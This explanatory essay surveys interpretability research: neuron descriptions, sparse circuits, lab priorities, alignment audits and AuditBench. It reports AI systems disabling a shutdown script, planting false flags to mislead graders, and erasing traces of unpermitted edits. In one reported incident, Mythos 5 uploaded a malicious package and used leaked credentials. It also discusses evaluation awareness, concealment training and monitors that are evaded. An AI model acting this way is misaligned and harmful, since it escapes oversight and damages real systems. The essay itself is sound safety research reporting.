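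A better test is whether a description of a neuron predicts when it fires. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents describe neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its neurons for any one token. Another model then used each description to judge whether the neuron would fire on a passage, and was right 95% of the time. In a more demanding test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then filled in the strong activations that its description implied. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a procedure could have repaired. Some descriptions also helped the agents write text that made a neuron fire more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text, so those descriptions did more than summarise examples the agents had seen.

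The 95% is less impressive than it seems because the comparison was with random text. If a neuron fires on mentions of Colorado, a judge can do very well just by rejecting text unrelated to Colorado. Distinguishing Colorado from Utah would be harder. A description could also omit a neuron's rare second role and score almost as well on this test.

Tigges and colleagues also found that most activations barely matter. When they ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. A small rise in loss can still mean a noticeably weaker model. In a scaling law that Jared Kaplan and colleagues fitted in 2020, loss falls as the 0.05th power of training compute, so a 2.9% rise corresponds to a model trained with

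$$1.029^{-1/0.05} \approx 0.56$$

of the original compute. The law comes from much older models, so this is only a rough guide. It suggests a smaller cost than the 90% of compute that the 2024 autoencoder lost, but the two experiments are not equivalent. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions, while Tigges and colleagues left the strongest 7.8% of activations exactly as they were. They showed that a model can do without its weak activations, which is a long way from showing that people understand the strong ones.

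Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, found similar signs in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" in response to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about the Gospels. The program, John the Ripper, shares that name with the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

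### Less than 0.01%

Cammarata's critics mostly dispute how much his findings matter. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch and says it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on mathematical explanations of neural networks, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

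There is no agreed unit for measuring a model's inner workings, so Hilton's number is best read as a judgement that the work has hardly begun. That judgement and Cammarata's 90% can both be true. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 MLP neurons each, or about 1.6 million neurons and 3.3 million poles, so the 2% to 4% that the audit could not explain come to between 65,000 and 130,000 poles. A list of what every neuron does would also leave out how neurons work together. Neurons in one layer can influence those in the next through 655 million possible pairings, before counting the attention heads.

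Small errors also accumulate, so even when most descriptions of individual neurons are right, a complete explanation built from them may rarely be right in every part. Suppose an explanation of one answer involves 100 neurons, and each neuron's description is right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all 100 descriptions will be right only 0.95¹⁰⁰ of the time, or about 0.6%. The explanation would be useful more often than that, because many answers could still be explained with a few descriptions wrong.

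Cammarata accepts part of this criticism. He says that some people have taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. testingthewaters (2026) raises another complaint in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a forum post that otherwise praises Goodfire's work, recalling that Elhage and colleagues originally wanted interpretability to help anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A description that predicts when a neuron fires on ordinary text may not help with that.

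If the neuron results hold up, their main benefit is that researchers could study a model's own parts without first training a second network to approximate them. This would avoid the errors that such approximations introduce and give researchers a much better starting point for understanding a large model, though judging by Hilton's figure, much work would remain.

### Models built to be understood

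Leo Gao still thinks researchers should aim for complete understanding. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Gao compares the partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives small clues that can add up to a misleading picture. A proper debugger lets the programmer see everything at once, including mistakes nobody thought to look for. Gao considers complete understanding most valuable when researchers cannot settle a question from behaviour, such as whether a model is scheming. Gao also expects deep understanding to carry over better to future AI systems that differ from present ones.

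Gao's main evidence comes from models trained to be easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was not zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for the network to spread a computation over many parts. The researchers gave the models simple tasks and removed every part of the model that a task did not need.

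One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first layer, one neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where the model outputs the matching mark. This circuit could still do the task when the researchers ablated the rest of the network, and the model failed without it.

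At the same level of performance, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models. Some of the explanations also let the researchers predict a model's behaviour. One circuit computed how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole context. The researchers correctly predicted that a long enough context would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets.

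Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers also had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and Kimi K3 has tens of thousands of times as many parameters. Making sparse models larger improved the trade-off between ability and interpretability, and the researchers had some early success in using them to explain parts of ordinary models. The experiments show that a language model can contain circuits simple enough for a person to follow from beginning to end, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary models.

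### Google DeepMind's turn to practical tasks

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* said that the company's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, had stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely. Nanda had earlier worked out how a small network uses rotations to add numbers. The team now starts from a specific safety problem, chooses a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first.

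Its experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason. The team spent much of 2024 making the autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, but could not say how useful a given improvement was. It learned more by trying to use them. The researchers had expected a probe built from a few readable features to handle unfamiliar inputs better than an ordinary linear probe. In March 2025, they reported that when they tested this on detecting harmful requests, the ordinary probes did better. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing chosen knowledge from a model, known as unlearning.

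Autoencoders were more useful when nobody knew what to look for. For example, researchers used them to discover that models represent whether they can recall facts about a particular person or thing. The team concluded that autoencoders are good for discovery, but that researchers who have a clear question do better to build a dataset for it. It cut back its work on autoencoders because the results did not justify the effort the field was putting in.

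The post also lists reasons why near-complete reverse-engineering seems "far out of reach". They include superposition, the persistent errors of learned dictionaries, and self-repair, as when the backup heads took over in GPT-2 small. Models now also use long chains of thought and outside tools, so there is far more to explain than a single run of the network. Models designed to be interpretable show no sign of becoming cheap enough for frontier use.

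Cammarata's essay, published ten months later, directly concerns only some of these obstacles. If he is right, superposition is a much smaller obstacle and researchers could often do without learned dictionaries, but self-repair and the length of agentic tasks would still be obstacles. This may be why Nanda, according to *Media Monitor*, called the essay interesting but not a significant update to the big picture.

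Google DeepMind also argues that complete understanding is often unnecessary. Its researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. They did this by reading the model's chain of thought, without needing to examine its activations. The chain of thought suggested that the model was confused by two incompatible instructions, to finish the problems and to let itself be shut down, though its behaviour had looked like a wish to survive. When the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

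Critics of the new approach worry that it will crowd out other research. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin pursuing only plans that would produce results within ten years. One reply is that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a later forum post, objects to judging interpretability against black-box methods, which don't require the same extra work. If researchers do this, it argues, the projects that survive will be those that beat black-box methods on a task, whether or not they taught anybody how the model works.

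Google DeepMind answers that the task can be a test of understanding. Researchers might predict which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour, or try to find a goal that colleagues have secretly trained into a model. Gao's bracket prediction would also count. This answer addresses much of the objection if researchers choose such tasks. It addresses less of the objection for work that may take many years to produce any predictions, and the team agrees that some of the field should continue such work.

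### Anthropic's turn to present-day safety

Anthropic's interpretability team was the best-known advocate of full understanding. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities shifted substantially over the previous year, towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

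Lindsey's reasons are mainly about demand. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking", but the written reasoning they would normally read is becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

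The two teams have therefore moved in a similar direction for partly opposite reasons. Google DeepMind found it could learn so much from a chain of thought that it saw less need for elaborate white-box methods. Anthropic expects chains of thought to become less useful, so it sees more need for methods that read activations. If Anthropic is right, an investigation like the one into Gemini's shutdown script may not work on later models, because a model's confusion might not appear in its chain of thought.

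### Impossible, too slow or unnecessary

Neither team says that complete understanding is impossible. Google DeepMind writes that it cannot rule out success with more time and investment. Nanda has been more pessimistic about the robust guarantees that some people want. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, a forum thread, quotes him as seeing no "realistic world" in which researchers understand enough to give them.

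The changes of priority are much better evidence that the work is too slow for the deadlines these teams have set. Google DeepMind wants results within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence arrives within two to five. Anthropic's deadline is shorter. Even a programme certain to succeed in 20 years would miss both deadlines.

Explaining a model may become faster, because AI agents can now do a growing part of the work. In 2023, explaining a network with 512 MLP neurons took people a great deal of manual effort. In 2026, Tigges and colleagues had agents run experiments and write descriptions for a model with far more neurons. If the main constraint is labour, complete explanations could arrive sooner than either team assumed. More agents will help less if the main problem is that nobody knows how to combine millions of neuron descriptions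 into an account of what a model will do.

Whether a model must be completely understood depends on the question. To find out why the warranty assistant agreed with the customer about his kettle, a retailer might need to understand only a few attention heads, and could check the answer by disabling them. To promise that the assistant will never flatter anybody, the retailer would also have to know that nothing else in the network, including the parts that remain unexplained, could produce the same behaviour.

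## What internal evidence adds to an audit

An alignment audit investigates a model for hidden or unintended behaviour. Auditors nearly always have the model's replies, and often its chain of thought and training data, so activations are worth reading only if they add something to these. Internal evidence can suggest a hypothesis, corroborate one, reveal something that does not appear in the model's output, or support a claim that a fault is absent.

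These jobs require very different levels of reliability. Suppose a description of the warranty assistant's activations mentions that the customer seems to be a lawyer. If an auditor only wants ideas for tests, such descriptions are worth reading even if nine in ten are wrong, because the tests will expose the errors. But if the retailer wants to promise that the assistant treats lawyers like everyone else, the auditor has to know how often the tool would miss special treatment, which a few impressive finds can't show.

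### Suggesting where to look

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to people who had written entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated this with a natural language autoencoder, which describes a model's internal activations in text. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the descriptions repeatedly included the idea that Russian was the user's real first language. This idea appeared even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the prompt. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

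The researchers then looked at five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the descriptions named the right language well before the model used it and hardly ever mentioned any other foreign language. NLA descriptions contain many made-up details, but details made up at random would be very unlikely to match the right language all five times.

The model's fixation on the user's "real" language suggested a mistake in the training data. Somebody might have translated foreign-language prompts into English and left the responses in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to detect faint traces of the original language in a prompt and answer in that language. The researchers later found training examples like this.

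The match is persuasive, though a more direct test would be to retrain the model without those examples and see whether the switching stopped. Someone could also have found the examples without an NLA, by searching the data for responses in a different language from their prompts. But the descriptions gave the researchers a good reason to try that search, when many others were possible and the fault might have come from another stage of training.

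### Corroborating an explanation

In the arithmetic case described earlier, Opus 4.6 reported the answer 491 although the rigged tool had returned 492, and it did not mention the conflict. Automated behavioural tests found this fault without internal evidence, but the model's replies did not show whether it intended to deceive the user.

The NLA descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think the model registered the discrepancy as it wrote and had not planned to deceive. The descriptions also suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that result, which the attribution graph confirmed.

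Agreement between an NLA and an attribution graph is stronger evidence than a second NLA description would be, because the two tend to fail in different ways. NLA descriptions tend to include false details, while attribution graphs leave things out. But the graph supports only the claim about where the number came from. The claim about intent still depends on the NLA descriptions not having mentioned deception earlier, and they can easily omit something.

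Researchers sometimes use internal evidence to investigate a hypothesis they already have. Opus 4.6 occasionally kept giving a wrong answer, such as 48, even though its written working repeatedly arrived at 24. The researchers already suspected that it had memorised mathematics problems with incorrect answers, and they used an NLA to investigate.

### Revealing what a model leaves unsaid

The most interesting cases for safety are those where a model's written reasoning omits something important. Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic examined a training episode in which the instructions prohibited macros (short commands that expand into longer code). The model used a macro anyway, put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script, and wrote nothing about why. The NLA descriptions mentioned a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead it.

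Anyone reading the script could see that the line was false, but it might have been left over from an abandoned plan to avoid macros. The descriptions make a deliberate trick more likely. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes a similar case. Mythos Preview inserted code that gave it permission to edit something it should not have had access to, then removed the traces and described the removal as innocent tidying. Researchers found active representations of "strategic manipulation" and "concealment", and the tool that puts activations into words labelled the action a "cleanup to avoid detection". Anthropic emphasised that such cover-ups were extremely rare.

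In both cases, the transcript already showed the suspicious act, and the internal evidence concerned the motive. Such evidence would be more valuable where the act looked innocent. But NLAs take too much compute to run on everything a model does, so auditors usually need some other reason to choose a transcript.

### Measuring unspoken suspicion of a test

Evaluation awareness can appear in a model's activations without appearing in its written reasoning. One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer after learning that he is about to have it replaced and that he is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined, and its written reasoning did not mention a test. The NLA's account of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

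To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's transcripts, had the NLA describe the activations there, and had another model, the grader, check the descriptions for references to being tested. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if the grader found at least one such reference. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

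Nobody can directly observe what a model believes, so the researchers changed things that should make Opus 4.6 more or less suspicious that it was being tested, and checked whether the measure moved as expected. They first compared evaluations with real use. The measure flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions at Anthropic, both about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. With only 50 coding sessions, the true rate for ordinary use could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation only slightly above 5% may not differ from ordinary use.

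The researchers also steered the model using a direction calculated from the difference in activations between a prompt that announced a test and a matched prompt that didn't. On all six evaluations, adding this direction raised measured awareness and subtracting it lowered it. This evidence is weakened by the fact that the NLA was reading activations the researchers had just altered, so it may have detected the alteration regardless of how it affected the model. More reassuringly, in three tests from an earlier audit, the model also expressed less suspicion in writing as researchers subtracted more of the direction.

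Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness was the same or lower on all eleven, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

The measure therefore probably rises and falls with the model's suspicion, but its absolute level means little. If suspicion shows up at a fraction *f* of the tokens in a response, the chance that 50 random tokens include at least one of them is

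$$1 - (1-f)^{50}$$

which is over 99% when *f* is 10% but only about 39% when *f* is 1%. The blackmail test showed this weakness. Its responses ran to thousands of tokens, and the measure found less awareness than the model had openly written down. Even next to a written suspicion, the NLA descriptions did not mention one, so taking more samples would not fully solve the problem. A low score is poor evidence that a model was unsuspecting.

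In 2025, Anthropic examined whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested, and described the work in the model's system card. Its researchers identified internal representations related to recognising tests and artificial situations, and suppressed them during alignment tests. Some kinds of misbehaviour became more common, though generally no more common than in earlier models. Some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on those representations.

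This experiment changed the model's apparent suspicion without changing the test, which is hard to do by rewriting prompts. Its interpretation is still uncertain, because a representation of "this looks fake" might also help a model recognise a real fraud. Suppressing it would then make the model less careful as well as less suspicious.

### What Mythos 5 believed about the internet

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a piece of data from a fictional company. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them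 leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic concluded that the models probably believed this. By September, Anthropic thought that Claude's statements alone did not justify such strong claims about what Claude believed.

The best evidence for this change of mind came from behavioural experiments. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs the original had received during the incident, one at a time and without the surrounding conversation. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, only about 1% of the model's actions came with reasoning that clearly identified the system as real.

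The researchers also restarted the model from chosen points in the transcript after editing what it had just seen. When they added realistic details, such as genuine-looking certificates, just before the model committed to the malicious upload, the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, with or without those details. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the upload instead.

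Anthropic also used an NLA and the template lens, a tool that scores how closely an activation resembles the average activation preceding a given word. Anthropic treated agreement between the two tools as meaningful evidence. The results "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or expressed more confidence than that state indicated. This internal evidence slightly strengthened the claim that the model's reasoning was biased, but the claim does not depend on it.

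Anthropic says it generally trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This ranking is odd for the Mythos 5 case, where the written reasoning was the evidence in doubt. The follow-up answers were also unreliable. When researchers described a question about real-world harm as a private note that operators would not read, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. An automated monitor that read the chain of thought would have missed the incident, because the model's reasoning led it to classify everything as unreal. A monitor based on activations might be less affected by such reasoning, but it would need much stronger signals than Anthropic found.

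### Belief, acceptance and behaviour

The Mythos 5 case illustrates a problem raised by the philosophers Friedman and Duede (2026) in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. They criticise a common method of attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to language models. Researchers using this method find an internal representation, check whether it has the defining features of, for example, a belief, and if it does, conclude that the model has one.

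The main worry about a probe that separates true sentences from false ones is that it may be detecting something other than belief. A person can accept something for practical purposes without believing it, as a defence lawyer may accept a client's innocence for the length of a trial. Belief and acceptance both guide action and can both cover many subjects, but beliefs respond to evidence and stay fairly stable across situations, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. The probe could be detecting either. It could also be detecting a related property, such as whether experts widely believe the sentence, if that property fits the labels almost as well.

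Friedman and Duede give examples of how this goes wrong. A probe for truth trained on affirmative sentences failed on negated ones. In a network trained on the board game Othello, researchers got very different results depending on whether they looked for black and white pieces or for "mine" and "yours".

One can distinguish belief from acceptance in a person by changing the evidence or the stakes and watching what the person does. Friedman and Duede argue that researchers must do the same with language models, by varying their training, instructions, prompts, available tools and conversation history. They borrow an analogy from the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues, who doubted that anyone would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. They also describe research on weakly electric fish, which scientists had tested with electrical signals applied to the whole body. The scientists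 realised only after watching the fish hunt that prey produce much narrower signals, and this discovery led them to a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

Anthropic's experiments on Mythos 5 come close to what Friedman and Duede recommend. Better evidence that the situation was real changed what the model wrote but barely changed what it did, which is hard to explain if it was acting on a sincere belief that it was in a simulation. But the model mostly stopped when told outright that the situation was real, so the belief must have had some effect. Labelling an activation "simulation" would not have shown whether the belief was guiding the model's actions.

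The argument is strongest against probes, because they only detect correlations. Researchers already judge ablation and steering by their effects on behaviour. For instance, they know that the word "reward" in an NLA description of Opus 4.6 mattered because changing it to "penalty" altered the model's answers. Most interpretability researchers could therefore accept the claim in the paper's title. Friedman and Duede go further and doubt that internal methods provide even the largest part of the explanation, though they agree that the work is worth pursuing. Their alternative also has a weakness, because a model that recognises experiments may behave the same way in every context that researchers set up.

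### Audits with a known answer

Case studies of real models can't show how often internal evidence helps, because nobody has a complete list of those models' faults. Researchers therefore plant a fault in a model and see who can find it.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. They gave it to four teams who did not know its objective. The three teams that found the objective had both the model's weights and its training data, while the fourth had neither. The three teams' success therefore cannot be attributed to internal access alone, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that success in earlier audits of this model depended crucially on the training data.

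Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an NLA could replace the data. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned from an invented research paper about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training had taught it to act on 47 of them. The auditor, an AI agent, succeeded if it found that the model's odd behaviours all came from knowing about these biases and exploiting them.

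Agents that could only chat with the model and use an NLA sometimes succeeded. Typically, the agent noticed chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the response, and found a description that mentioned "known reward model biases". Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They contained a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea connecting the chocolate to everything else.

This is the best controlled evidence that internal tools can reveal what a model conceals, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers used earlier work on the same model to choose the layer for their NLA. An NLA from a later layer mentioned individual biases but not their common cause, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to read. The researchers also revised the scoring rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because they thought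 the previous rules undervalued it. When agents could search the pretraining data, which contained the invented paper, a simple text search worked so well that the NLA added nothing.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing tools on many more models. They made 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. Further training, weaker for some models and stronger for others, taught them not to admit the behaviour.

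The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. At the end, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool set.

The best tools were black-box techniques that used the model in unusual ways. In text completion, the model continues text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, it continues a reply the auditor has begun. These techniques helped only when a second model generated many varied inputs.

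| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, with varied inputs from a second model | 58.0% |
| Chat and user sampling, with varied inputs from a second model | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling, with varied inputs from a second model | 51.6% |
| Chat and any one of these techniques, without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

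White-box tools never ranked higher than second. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference with models that had learned from conversations. After the stronger concealment training, they lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points on average.

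How much the black-box tools helped also depended on how the model had been trained. Text completion found the hidden behaviour in over 80% of runs on models that had learned it from documents, probably because continuing raw text closely resembles what those models did in training. On models that had learned it from conversations and had the stronger concealment training, no tool of any kind beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points. The main result therefore shows which tools best find faults planted in a particular way, and a fault that arises by accident may not resemble them.

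The agent failed to use good evidence that some tools produced. It often neglected a tool altogether, and it never tried text completion without the second model in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. With prefilling, it often began the audited model's replies with words that model would probably have written anyway.

Other tools distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. This may be why the agent did so much worse with honesty steering than with no tool.

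The agent also had trouble turning evidence into the right hypothesis. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers that the tests expected. Sparse autoencoder features gave the agent a useful clue, the input and output formats of competitive programming, but it asked general questions about puzzles and code. The agent made better use of such features when looking for a hidden bias against AI regulation. On one model, it found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, where features related to governance and criticism of governments led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and 15 with the best black-box tools.

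### Why the case studies look better

Much of the difference between AuditBench and the Claude case studies comes from where the investigation starts. Anthropic's researchers already had a strange transcript and wanted to know what had caused it. The AuditBench agent had to find the strange behaviour first. This mostly means trying many different inputs, which black-box tools do well. The agent's sparse autoencoders and activation oracles read activations from 50 general questions. If a model shows its bias only when someone asks about a particular law, those activations may contain little sign of it.

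The NLA experiment supports this explanation. The NLA helped agents find the common cause of the odd behaviours, but it did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found. AuditBench scores only whether the agent identifies the behaviour, so help in finding the cause would not raise the score.

AuditBench appeared in February 2026, before Anthropic published its NLA paper, and its white-box tools did not include an NLA. Its investigator was also a small model working alone, while Anthropic's researchers could follow up with attribution graphs and searches of the training data. A more capable agent might close some of this gap.

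The case studies also look better because researchers tend to publish investigations in which a tool helped. The Russian case includes no count of how often an NLA suggested a plausible cause that turned out to be wrong. AuditBench counts every failure, so it is a better guide to how often tools help with a blind search, while the case studies show what the tools can contribute once a search has found something.

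### Ruling a fault out

A clean audit supports a claim of absence only to the extent that the audit would have found the fault. Let *p* be the probability of a fault before the audit and *d* the probability that the audit detects it if it is there. Ignoring false alarms, the probability that the fault is present after a clean result is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

If *p* is 10% and *d* is 22.2%, the average success rate on AuditBench's hardest models, a clean result lowers *p* only to 8.0%. If *d* is 86.6%, the success rate of text completion on the easiest models, a clean result lowers *p* to 1.5%. These numbers are only illustrative, since a real audit uses many tools and far more effort. Nobody knows *d* for faults that weren't deliberately planted.

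One limit on *d* applies to all the tools in these audits, because they read activations and a model has activations only for inputs that somebody has run. Anthropic's testing before the release of Mythos 5 did not reveal misalignment as severe as the incidents later showed. The tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no permitted solution. An NLA could not have described the model's state in a situation that no test created. Yet the fault was not rare under the right conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in separate testing by the UK AI Security Institute, where internet access was deliberate, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

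Developers already use internal evidence as a small part of their case that a model has no severe faults. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview argues that earlier Claude models would have shown warning signs if they had been consistently pursuing dangerous goals, because they were not good enough at hiding such goals. It also says Anthropic is "further reassured" by a "limited amount" of white-box investigation, though the main argument would be almost the same without this evidence.

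In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed that its models were very unlikely to have severe misalignment that was both unknown and pervasive. It gave four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, deliberate attempts to train misaligned ones, the details of the training process, and the alignment assessment. Anthropic describes each argument alone as showing only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" if they are reasonably independent, but much less if a single undetected problem, such as a model's ability to hide misbehaviour, could undermine several at once.

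METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. But their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than the success of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

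Their review was fairly lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not investigate the models themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right about why the risk is low, the reassurance will weaken as models become more capable, unless auditors can show that their methods would detect a dangerous model.

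## Predicting a trained model's behaviour on new inputs

An explanation of a model's past behaviour may be true without helping to predict what the model will do next. The researchers who traced Claude Opus 4.6's Russian replies started from a strange transcript and looked for its cause. To make a prediction, they would have had to choose an untried prompt and say in advance which language the model would reply in.

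Predictions can also distinguish between explanations that fit the known cases equally well. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a translation model choosing between gendered words. The model might use a person's profession as a proxy for gender, or use gender directly. Researchers can find reproducible evidence for both explanations, but the two imply different translations of unusual sentences, so researchers must test the model on such sentences to learn which explanation should guide a repair.

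A trained model's behaviour is easiest to predict on typical inputs, such as next week's warranty questions if they resemble last week's. It is harder to predict on out-of-distribution inputs, such as a court judgment pasted in by a customer when no customer in the training or test data did this. The hardest predictions to make are worst-case ones, which must hold for every permitted input or at least put an upper limit on how many can go wrong.

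### Forecasting the rest of a run

A reasoning model may write for pages before it answers, which leaves time to predict the answer from an unfinished chain of thought. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) made such predictions from models' activations in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*. They tested four open models for six behaviours, including refusing harmful requests, obeying instructions planted in a document, and siding with users whom most readers of an internet forum had judged to be in the wrong.

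The prompt often did not settle the outcome before the model began to write. Depending on the model and the behaviour, between 23% and 88% of prompts led to both outcomes over ten runs. The researchers measured how likely each outcome was at a given point by cutting a response off after each sentence and having the model finish it ten times. In one case, the model complied 70% of the time when its response began with "Okay" and 40% of the time when it began with "Alright".

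The researchers then trained a linear probe to predict these probabilities from activations at the end of each sentence. On new prompts from the same datasets, its average error was typically 0.1 to 0.2 for the three behaviours above and about 0.2 to 0.3 for multiple-choice questions on subjects such as wealth seeking. The probe identified the more likely outcome 64% to 91% of the time. Some of the error comes from the measurements, since ten completions give a rough estimate of a probability. When the true probability is 0.5, even a perfect prediction would differ from the estimate by about 0.12 on average.

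The probe did better than random guessing and better than always predicting the dataset's average. Neither baseline uses the chain of thought, so the comparison doesn't show whether someone who read the text could have done as well.

Kortukov and colleagues also trained a probe on activations from finished answers, in which the behaviour had already happened. It was clearly worse at forecasting the behaviour, especially early in the chain of thought. Researchers often build steering directions from such activations, so a direction that detects flattery in a finished reply may be poor at predicting flattery before it happens.

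Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, did compare their method with readers of the text. They further trained a copy of the model under study to make forecasts from one complete run (the prompt, the reasoning and the answer). One version predicts how often the model would give the same answer again, and another predicts how much the answer depends on each part of the prompt. With the warranty assistant, the second version could show whether the customer would have got the truth if he hadn't said how sure he was. Bazzani and Mossing had little success getting that kind of information from descriptions of activations.

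For two small open models, the forecaster was more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same text, and it used less than a ten-thousandth of their estimated computation. The main score was a rank correlation, which measures whether the forecasts put cases in the right order but not how far off a typical forecast was.

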